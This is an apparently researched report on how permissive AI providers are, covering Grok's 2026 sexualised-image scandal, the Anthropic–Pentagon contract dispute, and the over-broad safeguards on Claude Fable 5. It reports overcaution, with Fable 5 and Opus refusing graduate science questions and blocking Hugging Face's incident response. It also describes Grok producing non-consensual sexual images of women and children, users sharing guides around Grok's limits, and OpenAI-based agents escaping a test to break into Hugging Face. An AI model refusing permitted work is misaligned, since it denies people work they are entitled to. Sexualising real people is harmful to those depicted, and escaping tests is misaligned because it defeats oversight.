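When xAI launched Grok in November 2023, it said the chatbot would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Controversial opinions were part of the appeal, but Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Just Raised $20 Billion* reports that in July 2025 an update meant to correct what Musk called a "center-left bias" led Grok to produce antisemitic propaganda and call itself MechaHitler. xAI later said it had removed the posts and banned Grok from generating hate speech on X.

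Sexual content became a selling point that summer. In July xAI introduced Ani, a flirtatious anime companion that users could talk to. The next month it released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator whose "spicy mode" produced sexualised content and partial nudity, according to Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'*. The generator blurred some of the more explicit results, but a reporter for The Verge got topless videos of Taylor Swift on the first try, without asking for nudity. The reporter noted that Google's and OpenAI's video generators had safeguards against both nudity and celebrity deepfakes. RAINN, an American anti-sexual violence organisation, quotes that review in *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*.

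xAI wanted these features to attract users. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, report that the company embraced sexualised material as part of a push for growth and ignored internal warnings. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

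xAI did not sell permissiveness in every area. Its safety documentation for Grok 4, from August 2025, describes filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons.

### The images of January 2026

Grok has its own account on X, and anyone can ask it a question or tell it to alter a picture. In late December 2025 people began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Grok did so and posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

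Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images showing women and another to identify which of those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that researches online abuse, took a random sample and scaled up the result. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* uses a separate sample that AI Forensics, a research organisation, had already collected.

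| Estimate | Images analysed | Period | What it counted | Share | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |

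The first two totals differ partly because the Center counted men and children as well as women, and covered two more days. It also defined sexualised images broadly, including anyone in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center didn't examine the original photos or prompts, or establish whether the people shown had consented. Some of the 3 million may therefore be pictures adults requested of themselves.

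The estimate for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,300. Because the count is so small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if every age was judged correctly. Vergnolle describes the result as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because the Center's definition is wider than many legal ones.

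Even the lower total is very large compared with the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted at its peak in 2023. People could already make such images with other tools, including altered open-weight models, but those tools didn't post the result to a large social network where the victim and people she knew might see it. Grok's added risk came largely from combining easy editing with instant publication.

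### What X restricted

X first responded on 8 January by limiting image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still have Grok undress people, and users could still make graphic images for free on Grok's website, as Futurism pointed out at the time.

On 14 January X announced further limits that would stop anyone from using Grok's account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes the limits as a response to the global backlash. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still generate sexual content in private.

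Reuters found in early February that Grok was still producing near-nude images of real people on request. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). People were openly sharing guides to getting round the restrictions. The leotards and the untouched app reflect X's choice of what to restrict, but the guides suggest that its safeguards weren't very robust either.

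PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's Spicy Mode as a risk* quotes a general standard Musk gave in March, "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine". In the American film industry, an R rating means children under 17 may see a film only with an adult, so the standard is about how explicit an image is. It doesn't address whether the people shown agreed to appear, as actors in an R-rated film have. Lack of consent was the main objection to the January images.

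### Investigations, lawsuits and new laws

Governments reacted within days. Malaysia and other countries imposed bans, some of which ended after xAI added safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026). The bans were the quickest penalty, but they probably did xAI little harm because they were temporary.

The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. The case was still open when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October, and Ofcom had not issued the provisional findings that must come before any fine. By then it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. It set aside the part about children's access to pornography after X fixed a fault in its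 age checks. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom has also warned that current law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. It can act more easily on images that people share on X than on those they make privately in Grok's app. X's January limits made a similar distinction, whether or not deliberately, by covering Grok's public account but not the app.

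The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the outcome as undecided. X had produced three annual risk reports under the law, and none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that X should have covered it in the reports.

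In late 2025, before the image scandal, the European Commission fined X €120 million, mainly over its blue checkmarks, which regulators said could expose users to scams. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is challenging the fine in court and that the US Justice Department has applied to support it. Such support could reduce the penalties xAI expects for breaking European rules, and a competitor without it would have more to fear from doing the same.

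People suing xAI accuse it of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and of leaving out safeguards that are standard in the industry. xAI puts the responsibility on users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate such material, its first lawsuit against a user (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). If judges accept xAI's view, victims and the users who made the images will continue to bear most of the consequences, and the company will have less reason to change.

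SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and then had to describe the risks to investors before selling shares to the public. It had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* explains that complaints about Grok's sexualised images account for only part of that sum, although Clubic attributes all of it to Grok. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported that the filing also warned the company might lose access to certain markets because of the investigations. Losing access could hurt more than a fine, since a ban in a large country would also end X's advertising and subscription revenue there.

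A European Union ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make a clothed person in a photo appear naked, took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed the ban when it hadn't yet enforced its existing rules. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the ban fully enforced and extended to open-weight models and to "gateway" sites, which link to nudification tools from pages about particular people. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. For 22 of the 50, the association came from a gateway page. Most of the harm is on small sites, often offshore, so a penalty against X would do little to reduce it.

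New American and British rules require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours. The deadline gives X a reason to remove them faster, but it puts less pressure on xAI to refuse to generate them.

### App stores and payment firms

Apple and Google could have acted faster than any regulator by removing X and Grok from their app stores. In January, three Democratic senators asked them to remove both apps until Musk dealt with the images (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Instead, Grok rose in both stores' rankings as calls for its removal grew. Critics complained that the two companies had removed other apps for less serious problems (Molla, *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings*).

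Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, got much harsher treatment in 2025. Its card processor stopped serving it in May because the site allowed explicit AI-generated content, so Civitai had to find other ways to take payments. The same month, Civitai banned models made to depict real people.

X, by contrast, began charging for image creation during the scandal and seems to have had no trouble collecting the money. Its subscriptions were bringing in $1 billion a year by February, according to the investment research firm Sacra. The most likely reason for the difference is X's size. A payment firm that drops Civitai loses a small customer, but dropping X would cost it far more and start a public fight with Musk. If so, payment firms mostly discipline the sellers that would be hurt most by losing them, and a large developer can expect more leniency.

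Regulators could change that. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to withdraw from a platform. Shultz and colleagues propose giving app stores, payment firms and web hosts a legal duty to check what they support, which would make it harder for them to be more lenient with a large customer.

### More users, but how much money?

Grok's American market share rose from 1.9% in January 2025 to 14% in December and 17.8% in January 2026, according to Apptopia research cited in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). In the same data, ChatGPT has 52.9% and Google's Gemini 29.4%. The three shares add up to about 100%, so the 17.8% seems to be Grok's share among these three chatbots only. Kantrowitz (2026), who first reported the Apptopia data, put Grok at 15.2% of daily US users of chatbot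 apps, up from 1.6% a year earlier. That count probably includes smaller competitors such as Claude and Copilot.

About three quarters of the rise in Reuters' figures came before January, so the scandal can't have caused most of it, though it may have contributed to the rest. Kantrowitz found that downloads surged at the start of 2026, just as the undressing images became news. X's head of product reported record engagement in early January but didn't mention the images.

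Grok has a large share of app users, but under 2% of the American AI users in Zou's June 2026 survey called it their main assistant. Someone who opens the app every day to make pictures, and uses ChatGPT for everything else, would count toward Grok's share in Apptopia's figures but not in Zou's.

Images were a large part of Grok's use. In August 2025 Musk said that Grok Imagine had made over 20 million images in a day, according to ETCentric's *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, 'Spicy' Mode*. By February an xAI executive was claiming 6 billion in 30 days, or 200 million a day, six times what Google had reported for its own image generator. In June The Information reported that two recent xAI employees thought well over half of Grok's traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role-play and similar uses (quoted in Gruber, 2026). This is the best evidence that permissiveness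 attracted people to Grok, but it is an estimate by two people, and it measures traffic, much of which can come from a few heavy users.

The revenue figures are less impressive. SpaceX's AI unit, which includes both X and xAI, took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) points out that Twitter, now X, once made about 50% more than that in a quarter on its own. Sacra puts xAI's own revenue, without X's advertising, at about $500 million a year at the end of 2025. X includes Grok in some of its subscriptions, so these totals don't show how much people pay for Grok, let alone for its less restricted modes.

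The scandal didn't seem to deter investors. xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026, $5 billion more than its original target, at a valuation of $230 billion. SpaceX bought xAI for $250 billion a month later, but Musk ran both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

### Did permissiveness pay?

Distribution is the strongest alternative explanation for Grok's growth. X put Grok on its navigation bar and bundled it with paid accounts, and Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, told Reuters that this cross-promotion was probably the biggest reason. xAI also released a better model, Grok 4, in July 2025, the same month it introduced Ani. Google had no spicy mode, yet Gemini gained 12 percentage points in the year that Grok gained 16. Evidently, a chatbot backed by a large company's other products could take users from ChatGPT without relaxing its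 limits on sexual content.

The scandal also gave Grok a lot of free publicity. People may have downloaded it to make such images, out of curiosity about the scandal, or because Musk kept posting about it, and download counts don't separate these reasons. French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. If this allegation is true, the attention was part of what xAI gained.

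xAI also attracted customers who are hard to keep if it later becomes stricter. Novak (2026), in *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’*, obtained complaints about Grok to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The title comes from one of them. Another customer, who had got a refund from a bank, wrote that there had been "a mass cancellation". A single complaint can't establish that many people left or why, but the demand for no limits resembles the anger at AI Dungeon and Replika when they tightened their rules.

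The case therefore shows that permissiveness can bring in a lot of use, and that a large developer can survive a scandal that might have destroyed a small one. It doesn't yet show that permissiveness is profitable. In the two-firm model, s is positive but nobody outside the company can measure it, and most of L is still to come. The users arrived within weeks, but Ofcom and the Commission still haven't reached a decision after most of a year. That delay would appeal to a company that cares mainly about the next few months.

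xAI's largest rivals have not followed it into sexual images of real people. OpenAI's shelved adult mode looks like imitation, since the company announced it two months after Grok's spicy mode appeared, but that plan was for erotica. xAI may have had more influence on political speech, where Meta chose Grok as a comparison for Llama 4. The rivals' caution probably also helped Grok, because adults who wanted erotica couldn't get it from ChatGPT.

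## Can a government customer bargain restrictions away?

A government can bargain away most of the limits an AI provider places on its use of a model, judging by the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use, but the talks broke down over the last two. The department then signed with OpenAI, which accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but got some limits of its own into the contract. The dispute was about one customer's use of the models and did not change which requests from the public Claude or ChatGPT refuses.

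### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the department. Anthropic's military terms were already looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives a detailed history of the dispute.

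In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the US defence department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's AI contracts. In the memo, as quoted by longform.social, he also told them to buy models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

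Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two bans on different grounds in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but objected to them mainly because he thought today's models too unreliable to power them. He offered to work with the department on improving their reliability. He also objected to surveillance that the law allows. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude lawfully would therefore not rule out the surveillance that worried him.

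When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. It already had alternatives in Google, OpenAI and xAI, which had all won agreements the same size as Anthropic's in July 2025. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

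Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement with the department the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the main clauses, though The Intercept (2026) reported in March that neither side would release the full contract.

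| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| **General rule** | Most restrictions dropped, two kept | All lawful purposes, subject to the limits below |
| **Surveillance** | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies |
| **Weapons** | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
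| **Other high-stakes decisions** | Not in dispute | The model may not make decisions for which the same rules require human approval |
| **Department intelligence agencies, such as the NSA** | No general exclusion | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement |
| **Technical controls after deployment** | None that Anthropic can operate | Cloud only, with classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates, and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

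The weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's ban because it applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the department writes some of those rules itself. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so a later change wouldn't loosen it. But the published clauses specify a dated version only for the department's directive on autonomous weapons.

The surveillance clause comes closer to what Anthropic wanted. OpenAI and the department added the wording about purchased data on 2 March, after the first announcement, and it covers the example Amodei had given. If he is right that such purchases are legal, the department accepted a limit on a lawful use days after punishing Anthropic for insisting on one. But the new wording begins "consistent with applicable laws" and covers only intentional surveillance. It may not cover information about Americans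 that the department picks up while investigating someone else.

Anthropic had stricter rules, but OpenAI has stronger technical controls, at least on paper. Anthropic's two bans existed only in its contract. The military version of Claude scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the system can't block anything. OpenAI says its classifiers let it check for itself whether the department is respecting the limits.

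Outsiders can't inspect classified work, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI's controls achieve there. Amodei dismissed them as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. OpenAI argues that keeping its models in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on the device itself. That seems too strong, since a model running elsewhere could control a weapon over a data link.

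### Who controls a model during an operation?

The department argues, reasonably, that elected governments and their armed forces should decide which lawful operations to carry out without having to ask a supplier first. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. A government lawyer called this a demand for "an operational veto", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei replied in his public statement that military decisions belong to the department, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

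Michael also argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a battle. The evidence for this is poor. Anthropic can't reach a model once the department has deployed it, and it can't see what users ask. To update Claude, Anthropic has to supply a whole new model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

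However, a model can refuse a request because of its training, even without remote access. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the standard commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. A military user could meet a similar refusal that testing had missed, at a much worse moment. But this is a reason to test every supplier's model, and it applies at least as much to OpenAI, whose contract lets it update classifiers while the military is using the system. The department accepted more technical control from OpenAI than Anthropic had ever had, which suggests that its main objection was to Anthropic's claim to decide which lawful uses were acceptable.

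### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. She cited as evidence an email in which Michael told Amodei, the day after the designation, "we are very close here" on a new contract. Lin struck down one designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order. She also stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

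About a week after Lin's ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. On 25 September, two of three appeals judges upheld the second designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that they rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

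On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

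Both rulings leave the department free to reward a more permissive supplier. They differ on whether it may also punish a strict one, and that punishment could matter more than the lost contract. In the two-firm model, if a lax firm would win only 2 from its rival and bear an expected cost of 3, both firms stay strict. If a government then penalizes any strict firm by 2, going lax leaves a firm 1 better off, whatever its rival does.

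### What the dispute cost

Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. These were the company's own forecasts, made to win a lawsuit, and they assumed that all the measures would take effect. The losses on record are much smaller. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

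The wider ban on contractors made a large difference to these forecasts. Hegseth's original announcement would have forced any company that sells to the military to choose between the Pentagon and Claude. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei argued that the formal designation was narrower, covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

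OpenAI gained a contract for classified work, but its announcement gives no price. OpenAI said publicly that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk and asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms. OpenAI may have been sincere, but it also had a selfish reason to object to the designation, since the government could use the same penalty against OpenAI in a later negotiation.

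Refusing may also have won Anthropic some customers. In April the Washington appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. Its order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), cites evidence that Anthropic had benefited from its stand, with Claude reaching second place in the App Store. That ranking reflects a burst of downloads, which any company at the centre of a national news story might expect. It doesn't measure how many people went on to pay or gave up ChatGPT. In Zou's survey that June, far more people still named ChatGPT than Claude as their main assistant.

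Anthropic's best protection was probably the quality of its models, which gave it more to bargain with than a supplier with a weaker model would have had. In April it announced Mythos, a model for defensive cybersecurity work, and began briefing government agencies on it. Within weeks, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it. The NSA is part of the department that had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

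Anthropic had reasons besides money to refuse. Amodei says the company had already given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It also told the court that dropping the two bans would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company that cares less about such limits would presumably have given in sooner.

### The order against "woke AI"

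Trump called Anthropic a "woke company" when he banned it, but he had already issued a separate order in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a supplier breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem, the government can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

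In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to obtain basic documents from suppliers, such as the usage policy and a summary of how the model was trained and tested. Suppliers must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles.

The order doesn't require a model to refuse less. A chatbot could be neutral if it declined to write campaign speeches for either party, but writing them for only one would be hard to defend. A supplier might respond to the order by answering more political questions or by refusing more evenly.

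This rule is more likely than the military contracts to affect the public. Anthropic could give soldiers different terms without changing the Claude that everyone else uses, because those terms were promises about how the model would be used. The order applies to the model's answers. A company that sells nearly the same model to agencies and the public may find it cheaper to adjust the model for everyone than to maintain a separate federal version.

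## Have the big providers relaxed their limits on cybersecurity and biology?

Anthropic relaxed its limits on cybersecurity and biology in the summer of 2026, but only after launching Claude Fable 5 in June with much broader restrictions than its earlier models had. After the changes, requests for professional biology and exploit writing still went to weaker models. OpenAI kept its public model strict on cybersecurity and offered a far more permissive one to vetted customers. Many users complained about refusals and some turned to Chinese models, but Anthropic had promised looser limits on the day Fable 5 came out.

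### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Until then it had given models this capable only to selected security teams and companies that run critical software. Anthropic said in the launch post that classifiers would look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and users saw a notice.

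Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, but the rate varied widely with the user's work. A biologist could hardly avoid a fallback, while a programmer might never trigger one. At launch, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 would hand over most biology and chemistry requests. In August, the company described the same setting as blocking almost all biology queries.

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic no longer thought this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Anthropic's newest models beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies, although the company had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design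 a dangerous virus.

Anthropic also wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It later explained that building more precise safeguards first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Fable 5 was therefore stricter at launch than it would have been after a longer wait. If Anthropic hurried partly because of rivals, competition at first led to more refusals.

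Anthropic expected the strictness to be temporary. In its launch post, it promised to reduce false positives as quickly as possible and narrow the biology safeguards. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline as testing continued.

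### Complaints and lost performance

AI researchers objected almost at once to the rerouting of scientific and security questions, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported. The limits on biology were more awkward because Anthropic had promoted the model partly for drug discovery. After apologising for a separate safeguard it had hidden from users, the company told Fortune (2026) it was working to reduce false positives "as fast as possible".

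*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke. One user wrote that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Others reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task, which is a bigger problem for someone using the model as an agent.

Independent testers measured how refusals affected Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18%, the second-best result. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, its score fell to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures, which put it in 94th place. The safeguards must have stopped Fable 5 from answering close to four in ten of the questions. These are exam questions with known answers, so very few can have been worth blocking for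 their own sake.

Ordinary work was affected less. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks that fell back to Opus 4.8. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that roughly 15% of the tasks fell back. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool, passed 24.0% of the whole test. Without the fallbacks, Fable 5 would still have been slightly behind if it had passed the diverted tasks at the same 22.8% rate.

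Cybersecurity limits then tightened. Fable 5 returned in July from a suspension tied to US export controls, with a new classifier that flagged routine coding and debugging more often. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* cites a benchmark on which the model's overall score was about 10 points lower than in June. Scores fell most on tasks that involved monitoring running software and less on those that involved connecting systems.

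### The biology update

On 7 August Anthropic reported that a new classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 would now answer far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that these blocks still ruled out professional biology research and drug development.

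The change could have come from a higher threshold, a more accurate classifier or both. Suppose a classifier gives every request a risk score from 0 to 100 and the system blocks anything above 10. A question about a blood test scores 20, so it is blocked. Anthropic could raise the threshold to 30, which would let the question through along with any harmful request that scores between 10 and 30. Or it could keep the threshold at 10 and retrain the classifier until the question scores 5.

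Anthropic seems to have done some of each. Over several weeks it rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what it allows and blocks, and described harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says the new version is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones.

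In Anthropic's diagram, the blocked area at launch included a wide safety margin of requests that were almost certainly harmless. The August update narrowed that margin but still blocked the dual-use requests. This raised the refusal threshold, so Fable 5 now answers requests that look slightly risky and would previously have gone to Opus. Anthropic did not change its decision about which kinds of biology were too dangerous for the public. The improved classifier made it safer to block fewer other requests.

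It is hard to tell how much safer the new classifier is. Anthropic checked that it would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figures for how many harmful requests were missed before and after the change. The new classifier could be causing fewer fallbacks while missing more harmful requests.

Anthropic also described the 85% differently over time. In August the figure covered all biology-related fallbacks, but in September Anthropic wrote that the safeguards fired 85% less often for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose 80 of every 100 fallbacks came from elementary questions and 20 from professional research. If only the elementary ones fell by 85%, 32 fallbacks would remain, a total reduction of 68%. The two statements agree only if almost every fallback at launch came from a harmless, elementary question. That would fit the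 complaints, but it would also mean few professional biologists were still trying to use Fable 5 for their work.

Users whose biology questions were blocked also got better answers over the summer, without any change in the threshold. In June, blocked questions went to Opus 4.8, but by August the biology questions went to Opus 5, a newer model.

### The cybersecurity update

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its coding tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. This time the company openly changed what it allowed. It now treated looking for software vulnerabilities as defensive work and let Fable 5.1 do it. Requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks on a system) still went to Opus.

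Fable 5.1 also would not search for flaws in binaries, which are programs in the form a computer runs rather than the source code that programmers write. Anthropic didn't explain the distinction in its announcement. The reason is probably that people defending their own software have the source code, while an attacker studying someone else's product often has only the binary. But many honest researchers also study products they didn't write.

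Anthropic described the 60% drop as a fall in false positives, although blocking a search for vulnerabilities was correct under the old rules. The drop is also measured against the stricter safeguards Fable 5 had before the update, not those of June. Since a 60% fall leaves 40% of the earlier number, Fable 5.1 would still intervene more often than Fable 5 did at launch if the July classifier had multiplied interventions by more than two and a half. Some of the apparent relaxation in September may therefore have been the repair of a hasty change in July.

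Anthropic had made some technical progress by then. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that for Opus 5, the company used a probe that reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second check. The first test takes little compute and can be sensitive without blocking everything it flags. Opus 5 handed over fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5 did. But Anthropic had also kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, so it may have seen less need to restrict the model.

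The longer trend is towards stricter limits. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model, had no safeguards that blocked cybersecurity requests. Fable 5.1 is more restrictive, even after the September update. It is also much more capable, so answering the same request could do more harm.

### Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2

The best-known case of a company turning away from American models came in July, between the two versions of Fable. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, which made one of the company's servers run the attacker's code. The agent then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. It turned out to be running on OpenAI models that had escaped from a test.

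Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its security team first tried commercial models, but the work required submitting real attack commands and malicious code. The models' safeguards blocked these requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", the company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The models were Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Fable's fallback to Opus therefore didn't help, because Opus's safeguards also blocked the work.

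The team instead ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company. Hugging Face might have valued that privacy even if Claude had done the analysis, but it tried the commercial models first, so the refusals made it switch.

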